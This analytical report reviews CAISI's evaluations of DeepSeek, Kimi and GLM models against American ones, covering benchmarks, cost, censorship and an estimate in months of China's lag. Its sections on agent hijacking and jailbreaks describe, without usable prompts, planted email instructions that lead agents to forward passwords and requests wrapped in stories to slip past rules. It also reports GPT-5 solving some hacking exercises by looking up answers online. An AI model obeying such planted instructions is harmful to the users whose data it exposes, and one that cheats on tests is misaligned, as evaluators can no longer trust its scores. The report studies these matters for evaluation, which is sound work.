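Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals* that CAISI ran its own copies of DeepSeek's weights instead of using the company's service. This kept the test questions out of China and prevented DeepSeek from changing a model during testing. The developers of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 do not release their weights, so CAISI must have tested those models through a hosted service. This difference hardly affects results on mathematics problems, but it can affect tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

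In the knowledge and mathematics tests, a model answers written questions, and a grader checks its answers against the correct ones. In the software and hacking tests, the model works as an *agent*, using tools over many steps. A program called a *harness* passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and prompts it for the next step, until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget of *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. CAISI weights the tokens, so some kinds use up the budget faster than others. According to NIST, CAISI kept this method when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 the following year, citing the 2025 report.

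Testing a model with a small budget can underestimate what it can do. UK AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow, and solved some hacking tasks for the first time. This began with models from about November 2025. Earlier models tended to get stuck however large their budget was, so CAISI's limits probably did little to lower the results of the models it tested in September.

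### Performance

In December, CAISI added Kimi K2 Thinking to its evaluations and published scores on eight public benchmarks. Each score is the percentage of tasks the model solved.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (attacking known software flaws) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
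| Cybench (hacking-competition exercises) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| MMMLU (similar questions in many languages) | 82.7 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 77.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
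| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

NIST announced that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than V3.1 in software engineering and hacking. This figure is relative to V3.1's score. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 led V3.1 by 12 percentage points, or 22 per cent more tasks. On each of the two hacking benchmarks, the best American model solved more than 80 per cent more tasks than V3.1. On MMLU-Pro, V3.1 was only about one point behind.

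The best American model varied by benchmark. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics competitions, and Opus 4's Cybench score was much closer to V3.1's than to GPT-5's. Anyone choosing a model to download can compare V3.1 with gpt-oss, which beat it on both hacking benchmarks and lost to it on the other six.

When CAISI later read the records of its agents' work, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench exercise by looking up the answer online, according to NIST. Cybench has 40 exercises, so even if all three cases came from a single run through the set, they would account for only 7.5 points of GPT-5's 33.5-point lead over V3.1.

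A more serious objection concerns SWE-bench Verified. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, found CAISI's scores for V3.1 close to DeepSeek's own on the knowledge tests but far lower on this benchmark. DeepSeek had reported 66.0 per cent, 11 points more than CAISI measured. Lambert and Brand blamed a weak harness, and argued that the harness affects the result as much as the model does.

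The American models also scored below their developers' figures. OpenAI had reported 74.9 per cent for GPT-5 and Anthropic 72.5 per cent for Opus 4, and CAISI's scores were 12 and six points lower respectively. On the developers' figures, the best American model would still solve 13 per cent more tasks than V3.1, compared with 22 per cent more in CAISI's test. Developers choose a harness that suits their model. CAISI used the same harness for every model, which makes the comparison fairer but is probably a worse guide to what a skilled team could get out of V3.1.

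### The cost of a solved task

Fortune (2025) reported in August that DeepSeek had priced V3.1 to undercut GPT-5, but CAISI found that one American model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar results across the 13 performance benchmarks. Both can be true because developers charge by the token, and some models need many more tokens than others to finish a task. The cost of running an agent grows especially fast because the model usually has to reread the whole record of its work at each step.

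One attempt costs the number of input tokens times their price, plus the number of output tokens times theirs. The cost per solved task is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. Suppose one model costs $1 per million tokens, uses two million tokens per task and solves half the tasks. Each solved task then costs $4. A second model costs $1.50 per million tokens but uses only 800,000 per task. If it also solves half, each solved task costs $2.40, despite the higher list price.

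CAISI chose GPT-5-mini because it performed at about the level of V3.1. When two models solve roughly the same number of tasks, the ratio of their total costs is close to the ratio of their costs per solved task. According to Ticong, CAISI's totals included retries and tool use. A saving of 35 per cent with GPT-5-mini means that V3.1 cost about 54 per cent more, not the 35 per cent more that MeriTalk reported.

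The result covers a single pair of models. GPT-5 and Opus 4 clearly beat V3.1 at hacking and software, but CAISI did not find that either was cheaper. The evaluation therefore does not show that any one American model was both better and cheaper than V3.1. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that CAISI acknowledged the limits of the pairing. The costs are also different for a company that runs V3.1 on its own computers, because it pays for hardware and electricity instead of paying by the token. Prices also change quickly. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 in 2026, DeepSeek was the cheaper choice on five of seven benchmarks.

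### Hijacked agents

NIST defines *agent hijacking* as an attack in which somebody plants malicious instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's emails, one of which contains an order to forward the user's passwords. The agent has to read that email to summarise it, and a badly defended agent treats the order as if it came from the user.

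CAISI tested agents with AgentDojo, a public framework that gives an agent tools and routine tasks in four simulated settings, including an office and a bank. The tester hides a malicious instruction in a document or message and checks whether the agent carries it out. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the agent does so. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed malicious instructions 12 times as often on average as agents built on the American frontier models.

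The underlying rates are more informative than a ratio like this, which depends heavily on the smaller number. If the American rate fell from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the ratio would double without any change in DeepSeek. Ticong reports that the original R1 tried to send out a user's two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, against 4 per cent for the American models. Daily Security Review reports that hijacked agents built on V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48 per cent of attempts, and those built on the leading American model in none. Either figure would give a company good reason to avoid these models if it lets an agent read messages from strangers. DeepSeek's newest model was also less secure than the one it had released three months earlier.

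The American advantage may be smaller against a determined attacker. According to NIST, CAISI had earlier found that an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks well, but attacks succeeded much more often once testers designed new ones for that model. AgentDojo's standard attacks were public long before September 2025, and American developers had time to train against them.

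### Jailbreaks

*Jailbreaking* means phrasing a request so that a model ignores its own rules, for example by placing it inside a story or a set of false instructions. CAISI applied a common jailbreaking technique to openly malicious requests. R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of them and the American reference models to 8 per cent.

Cisco, which sells security products for AI, had found similar results in early 2025. It ran an automated attack on R1 with 50 harmful prompts drawn at random from a public collection, and the model blocked none of them. Cisco suspected that DeepSeek's cheap training methods had weakened the model's safeguards.

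The result matters most to a company that puts DeepSeek's model behind a public chatbot, where any customer can try a jailbreak. It matters less for criminals who run the model on their own hardware. In its later assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) acknowledged that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, which applies to gpt-oss as well as DeepSeek.

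### Communist Party narratives

No standard test of political slant existed, so CAISI built one. According to Daily Security Review, it had 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, to which the models gave free-form answers in English and Chinese. CAISI had a list of the Communist Party's talking points for each question, and graders marked which ones appeared in the answer. A model's score was the average share of the listed points it agreed with.

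NIST announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American models did. The absolute rates were fairly low. Ticong reports that V3.1 echoed 5 per cent of the listed narratives in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

A count of this kind can also miss censorship. A model that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre repeats no talking point, so it would presumably score well. The think tank CEIAS describes a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* that counted refusals directly, using 145 politically sensitive questions and nine models. The Chinese models refused 30 to 60 per cent of the time and the Western ones at most 3 per cent. When the Chinese models did answer, they disputed the question, left out essential facts or made facts up more often than the Western ones.

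CAISI ran the weights itself, so the slant it measured comes from the model's training rather than a filter on DeepSeek's website, and developers can't avoid it by running the model on an American server. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance.

### Downloads

CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. The starting point was low because R1 came out only late that month. CAISI also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Ticong reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million requests there in its first four weeks, about a quarter more than the American open-weight model used for comparison.

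Download counts depend heavily on how analysts clean them. OpenAI came first in CAISI's chart of total downloads by developer. Lambert and Brand, who help compile a rival count, attributed this to GPT-2, a 2019 model that people still download in huge numbers. Their count excludes models older than ChatGPT and models that do not generate text. It also filters out suspicious jumps, some above ten million downloads for one model.

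CAISI's data also suggest that DeepSeek was the wrong company to concentrate on if adoption was the main concern. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) reproduces a passage from the evaluation about *derivative models*, which people make by modifying existing ones. Since February 2025, more derivatives of Chinese models than of American models had been uploaded to the sharing platform Hugging Face. Derivatives of Alibaba's models alone outnumbered those of Google's, Meta's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's combined, but CAISI tested no Alibaba model in September.

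### What Lutnick added

Lutnick's statement claimed more than the measurements supported on several points. "American AI dominates" describes the hacking scores reasonably well but the knowledge tests poorly, since V3.1 was close behind or ahead of Opus 4 on those. CAISI had written that including models in the evaluation did not "assert their superiority over any other model", as MeriTalk reported, and that its measurements had known limitations.

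Commerce Secretary Lutnick also concluded that relying on "foreign AI" was dangerous and shortsighted. Every foreign model in the evaluation came from DeepSeek, so the results provide no evidence about French or Canadian models and little about other Chinese ones. On X, Lutnick warned against letting adversaries "control AI". CAISI had shown that any attacker could easily subvert DeepSeek's models, which is a real danger, but not that DeepSeek or Beijing could control a copy running on someone else's computer.

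Some press coverage overstated CAISI's findings. Tom's Hardware reported that the American models had won all the tests, whereas CAISI had said they won almost every benchmark. It also reported that American models in general cost about 35 per cent less.

### The critics

The harshest critic was Eric Hartford, who has a stake in open weights because he develops "uncensored" models, which are trained not to refuse requests. His essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Much of the essay is about the motive behind the evaluation, but four of its objections concern method.

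Hartford complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Meta's Llama or those of the French company Mistral, and suspected that open models in general had weak safeguards. CAISI did include one open American model, gpt-oss, which Hartford considers very easy to jailbreak. NIST's announcement gives one average for the American models, so readers cannot tell from it whether gpt-oss did worse than the rest. Testing two or three more open models would have settled whether the weakness was general, with little extra work. Hartford also wanted a comparison with early American models such as GPT-3. Older models help to show how far behind a developer is, and CAISI used them in 2026 to estimate China's lag in months, though a customer in 2025 had no reason to care how GPT-3 behaved.

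Hartford's best argument is that CAISI, by counting downloads as a security concern, blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and downloaded weights, which do not. The same difference affects the jailbreak test. A commercial service may have filters that block harmful requests or answers, whereas downloaded weights come with only the safeguards the model learned in training. Filters could therefore have caused some of the gap between 94 and 8 per cent.

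The reply is that a company that downloads DeepSeek gets only the weights, so it needs to know how they behave on their own. Hartford in effect agrees, and advises developers to add a separate model that screens requests and answers. A fuller evaluation would have tested DeepSeek's models both with and without such a screen. Hartford also invites readers to run the weights, watch the network and confirm that no data leaves the machine. This is a good test for a chatbot, but a user who gives an agent access to email has given it a way to send data out, which a hijacker can use.

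On political narratives, Hartford argued that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese views, that this isn't a security flaw, and that CAISI never tested American models for American bias. The last point is correct. CAISI asked the American models its questions about China too, but it had no matching list of US government talking points, so its results can't show which models are more neutral overall. They can still support the narrower finding that DeepSeek's models repeat the Party's claims more often than the American models do. But many people would want to see CAISI's list of those claims before trusting one government's assessment of a rival's propaganda.

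Hartford complained that nobody could reproduce or check results from secret benchmarks. Testers have a good reason to keep questions private, since developers can train on public ones, by accident or on purpose. The performance findings also do not depend on the private tests. The American models' leads in hacking and software show up clearly on CVE-Bench, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, which outsiders can run. The narrative scores are not backed by any public test. CAISI could have published a sample of the questions with its marking rules and kept the rest private.

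Hartford wrongly described the cost finding as a claim about the price per token with no method behind it. But he was careful to say that he had found no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft in the evaluation, and this deserved more attention than it got. Ordinary tests seldom reveal a backdoor, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, but it does not support the rumours that Hartford says spread online after the evaluation came out.

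### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, on 6 November 2025. CAISI tested it that month and published the results on 12 December. The evaluation was much smaller than September's. It covered hacking, software engineering, science and general knowledge, and mathematics, using the eight benchmarks in the table and the same methods as before. CAISI also tested the model for censorship and counted its downloads.

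CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The published table alone cannot establish this, because it compares the model only with DeepSeek's and not with Alibaba's or Z.ai's. But Meinhardt and colleagues list scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis for about twenty Chinese open-weight models, and these support the finding. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 66, and none of the others scored above 62.

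CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics, though the scores were less uniform than that. The model gained nothing on Cybench but almost 14 points on CVE-Bench. That gain was larger than the 12-point American lead on SWE-bench Verified that NIST had presented in September as one of the largest gaps. Kimi K2 Thinking also had the highest score in the table on SMT 2025, slightly above GPT-5. In software and hacking, it remained well behind GPT-5 and Opus 4, both of which had been out for months.

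Artificial Analysis rated the model more highly, ranking it second in the world, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally*. It used a different set of tests, so the two results do not contradict each other. Token budgets may also explain some of the difference. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking used 140 million tokens, about twice as many as GPT-5. A model that uses so many tokens is more likely to run out of budget before finishing a task, though CAISI did not report how often this happened.

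CAISI expanded the questions and talking points in its censorship test and ran it in four languages. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed most of the problem. Its result in Chinese was level with that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. These figures are not comparable with September's because the questions changed, and the rise from V3.1's 12 per cent to 26 per cent may reflect only a harder test. The difference between languages is more reliable because it comes from one model and one set of questions.

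A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. CAISI took this as a sign of limited adoption. The model's size is probably part of the reason, since it takes up 594 gigabytes and needs a rack of expensive chips, while the smaller version of gpt-oss runs on a good laptop. Companies can also use a large model through a hosting service without downloading it.

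CAISI published no results on hijacking, jailbreaking or cost for Kimi K2 Thinking. A company choosing between Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 in December 2025 could use CAISI's results to compare how well the models repaired software, but not how easily an attacker could hijack them.

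## Measuring China's lag in months: DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026

CAISI's 2025 evaluations compared models one benchmark at a time, so officials had to work out for themselves how much a 12-point lead in software repair mattered. On 1 May 2026, CAISI's evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). A minister can understand that single figure without knowing what the benchmarks test. Axios reported that, until Kimi K3 came out in July, American policymakers and AI executives took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

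The eight months is a *capability lag*, the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a rival's model that performs equally well. To measure it, CAISI put 35 models on one scale of ability, fitted a trend to the best of them, and used that trend to convert a gap in ability into months.

### One scale for 35 models

CAISI's method, *item response theory* (IRT), comes from school examinations. If two students sit different papers, their marks are comparable only if the examiner knows which paper was harder. IRT uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate every student's ability and every question's difficulty together. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. For V4, it used results from 16 benchmarks.

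CAISI chose the simplest version of IRT, the one-parameter logistic model, in which the chance that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability of success, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, x is zero and the model has a 50 per cent chance of success.

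Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the successes and failures CAISI recorded. A task that most models fail gets a high δ, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high θ. A model doesn't have to attempt every task, because its results on the tasks it did attempt are evidence of its ability. V4 tried only some of the 285 hacking exercises in CTF-Archive-Diamond, so CAISI used IRT to estimate its score on the full set.

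SWE-bench Verified has 489 software repair tasks and one of the mathematics tests has 30, so if every task counted equally, software repair would far outweigh mathematics. CAISI therefore gave equal weight to each of five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and divided each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks.

The results are easier to read as *odds*, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves a task 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4 to 1. In the formula above, the odds equal e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI stretches the ability scale so that 400 points correspond to tenfold odds, as in chess ratings:

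ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4's, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80 per cent of the time, its odds are 4, and V4's are 4 divided by 14, or about 0.28. V4 therefore solves the task about 22 per cent of the time (0.28/1.28).

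The same 14-fold difference in odds produces a larger gap in success rates on harder tasks than on easier ones. V4 should succeed 88 per cent of the time on tasks where GPT-5.5 succeeds 99 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent of the time on tasks where GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time. On a benchmark split equally between these two kinds of task, GPT-5.5 would average about 75 per cent and V4 47 per cent. Odds calculated from those averages alone would differ only about threefold.

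### From points to months

For each country, CAISI plots the scores of its frontier models, those more capable than any earlier model from that country, against their release dates and fits a straight line by least squares. V4's lag is the number of months between the date when the American line reaches V4's score and V4's release.

A direct comparison gives the same lag. CAISI found that V4 performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier, in August 2025.

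V4's score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, which adds only about half a month of uncertainty to its lag. The American frontier rose by about 460 points in the less than nine months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or more than 50 points a month. The fitted line adds some error too. Scores also jump from one release to the next, so there is seldom an older American model with exactly the same score as a Chinese one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), explains that analysts can use the next American model up, the next one down, or the fitted line. For a single Chinese model, these three methods gave lags more than a month apart.

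CAISI later said, in describing its method, that its trend lines start with o1. Data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, support that choice, because a single line would not fit the periods before and after reasoning models appeared. On Epoch's index of AI ability, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

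The lag measures how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. For policy, it is usually more important to know how long China will take to match today's best American model, which the lag doesn't measure. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, by tomwong001, provides values read off CAISI's chart that allow a rough estimate. DeepSeek's R1 scored about 150 points in January 2025, and fifteen months later V4 scored about 800, a gain of about 43 points a month. At that pace, a Chinese model would reach GPT-5.5's level in roughly ten or eleven months, assuming that Chinese developers' supply of chips and money keeps growing as it has recently.

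Observers disagreed about whether the gap was growing. tomwong001 saw two lines with similar slopes on the chart, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggested that the real gap might be widening. Each line includes only a handful of frontier models, too few to settle the question.

### Where V4 fell behind

The table gives the percentage of each benchmark that the models solved, followed by their overall points.

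| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
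| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall points | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 came much closer to GPT-5.5 in mathematics than on most of the other tests, and an official who saw only the mathematics scores would conclude that China had caught up. V4 equalled GPT-5.5 on one of the three competitions, came within three points on the others and beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all of them. But every model in the table scored at least 90 per cent on these competitions, which left little room for a better model to score higher. V4 was six points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, 33 behind on ARC-AGI-2, 34 behind on PortBench and 39 behind on the hacking exercises.

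PortBench is CAISI's own held-out benchmark, kept private so that no developer can train on it. The model must rebuild a working command-line program (one that people operate by typing instructions) in a different programming language. CAISI then runs hidden tests on the copy, and the score is the highest percentage it passes.

V4 was only seven points behind on SWE-bench Verified, which also measures software engineering. The benchmark's repair tasks are public, so DeepSeek may have trained on them or on very similar ones. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored almost the same as V4 on both benchmarks, with 73 on SWE-bench Verified and 41 on PortBench. Either OpenAI's small model also benefited from public tasks, or PortBench is better at separating the strongest models from the rest. The second explanation may well be enough, in which case V4's PortBench score shows that it is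 weaker than GPT-5.5, but not that DeepSeek trained to the test.

V4 looked stronger on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI calculated from DeepSeek's figures that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report, estimated that V4 trailed the best models by about three to six months. The Council on Foreign Relations considered this broadly consistent with other estimates of a seven-month American lead. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagreed by a good deal less than the difference between two months and eight.

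V4 was also cheap. In CAISI's comparison, it cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences across the seven ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's price, but its output cost about a quarter less. For cached input, which is text the service has already processed and stored, DeepSeek charged less than a fifth of OpenAI's price. The low price for cached input helps most when the model works as an agent.

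CAISI counted only tasks that both models had solved, so the comparison leaves out money spent on failures. To choose the American model, it ruled out any that scored much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The price filter is questionable because price per token is a poor guide to cost per task.

### GLM-5.2 and the changed tests

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same method to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released on 16 June 2026. CAISI found the model similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. CAISI gave no lag in months this time, but the release dates imply a lag of about six months overall and four in hacking.

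The scores are weak evidence that China closed two months of the gap in less than two months. On each of the seven software, science and mathematics benchmarks used in both evaluations, GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two points of each other, a difference that chance could explain. GLM-5.2's clearest advantage was in hacking, where it solved 39 per cent of the CTF-Archive exercises, compared with an estimated 32 per cent for V4.

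CAISI had also changed the tests. The July assessment dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had one of its weakest results in May, and no longer covered abstract reasoning. It added ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's V8 software. CAISI did not explain the change. At least part of the apparent gain probably comes from the new mix of tests, so the two figures are not good evidence of a trend.

The assessment is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's stock market value on 17 July, so CAISI was still editing it at least nine days later. Kimi K3 had come out on 16 July.

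Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding. But GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent and Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, scored 80 per cent.

GLM-5.2 did better on security than earlier Chinese models. CAISI built a private test of agent hijacking that uses emails, calendar entries and documents. It tried 31 publicly available attacks, picked the one that worked best against each model in each situation, and then measured how often that attack succeeded on fresh examples. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to devise new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second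 test covered one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so the ranking is tentative.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked for a working attack without sounding criminal. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI described these results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, since they cover only prompting.

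### Could the method favour American models?

A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* wrote that a less charitable reading of the V4 evaluation's results was that "US models do best on benchmarks that only the US government can run". The commenter thought a Chinese government laboratory might well reach the opposite conclusion.

The description fits PortBench, but not the other two tests with large gaps. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps the puzzles semi-private, and CAISI describes its hacking exercises as public. CAISI also said it committed to the full set of benchmarks in advance, which would have prevented it from selecting only those on which V4 did badly. That is the right safeguard, but outsiders have to trust CAISI unless it publishes the list before testing. Committing in advance also doesn't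 correct any bias in the list itself.

CAISI could have done more to let others check PortBench. NIST itself advises evaluators to share a representative sample of tasks or, where that is impossible, to disclose their settings and how they looked for cheating. CAISI published its settings for V4 and promised a fuller description of PortBench later, but included no sample tasks.

*Elicitation*, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, is a more serious worry because they can unintentionally handicap an unfamiliar model. For V4, CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings, then reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to rule out mistakes in the setup. It did the same for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics competition. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

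These checks are reassuring about written questions but much less so about agent tests, where the surrounding software and the budget matter most. Two of V4's three large deficits came from agent tests. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in software and budget. Results can vary even on the same benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment and 24 per cent in the joint British and American test published on 23 July.

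Every model got the same agent software and the same budget of one million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and the hacking exercises. Each token the model writes counts as 1, and each new token it reads counts as 0.23. Every token it reads, new or repeated, adds another 0.02. An agent that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 500,000 are new and the rest come from rereading its record, uses 300,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 815,000 weighted tokens. As with Kimi K2 Thinking, a fixed budget may understate the abilities of a model that reasons at great length.

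The weights are also debatable. Domains count equally, and in May abstract reasoning had one current benchmark while mathematics had three, so ARC-AGI-2 could count for up to a fifth of the total and each mathematics test for no more than a fifteenth. Equal weighting is a sensible default without a better basis for choosing, but a military planner would give hacking more weight and a software company would give it less.

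CAISI's formula also reduces all of a model's abilities to one number. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) lists this assumption, called *unidimensionality*, among the standard assumptions of IRT, and notes that two models with equal accuracy can solve different kinds of problem. V4 is a mild example, since it was 199 points below Opus 4.6 overall but scored slightly higher on four of the nine benchmarks, all four in science and mathematics.

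IRT also works best with many test takers, and CAISI had 35. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a calibration of AI benchmarks that used more than 5,000 model records. With only 35 models, the difficulty of any single task is hard to estimate. A model's ability is easier to estimate because it is based on hundreds of tasks, and CAISI was prudent to use a formula with only one number per task. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) raises a broader concern, that benchmark data often don't meet the conditions the method was designed for. NIST has argued for explicit statistical models in AI testing partly because they show how uncertain a result is. However, CAISI's margin of 28 points doesn't cover the choice of tests, weights or agent software, which could easily shift the lag by a month or two.

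### Other measures of the gap

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey, concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". It relied on Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference that Stanford HAI gave as 2.7 per cent.

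The percentage means very little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing any votes. If Arena's points work like chess ratings, a 39-point gap means voters prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That is a narrow lead, but Arena measures which answer people like, often on questions both models can handle, while CAISI measures whether a model can finish a hard task at all.

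The leading American score on Arena rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, the 39-point gap represents about five months of progress, so Stanford HAI's "effectively closed" and CAISI's eight-month lag disagree much less than they seem to. Stanford HAI also had doubts about Arena, citing research suggesting that a high ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

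Epoch AI's index is the closest independent counterpart to CAISI's. Both use IRT, but Epoch AI's estimates how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability as well as how hard the benchmark is. Using this index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI's figure of eight months for V4 is well within that range. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, so V4's lag may be towards the high end for its time.

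The estimated lag depends heavily on which abilities an index rewards. In July, scaling01 put Kimi K3 one to two months behind on Artificial Analysis's index and four to five months behind on Epoch AI's. Agent work and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. Scaling01 found that, if the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on that index in late 2027 but never on Epoch AI's. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap shrank from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June. Like Arena's percentage, this figure can't be compared with a lag in months without knowing how fast the leading models were improving.

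None of these measures includes unreleased models. CAISI's May chart covered only publicly released ones. Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April, and its own staff had been using a version since February. A stronger unreleased American model would hardly change the backward-looking lag, because it would not alter the date on which American models passed V4's level, but it would lengthen the time China needs to catch up. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its launch.

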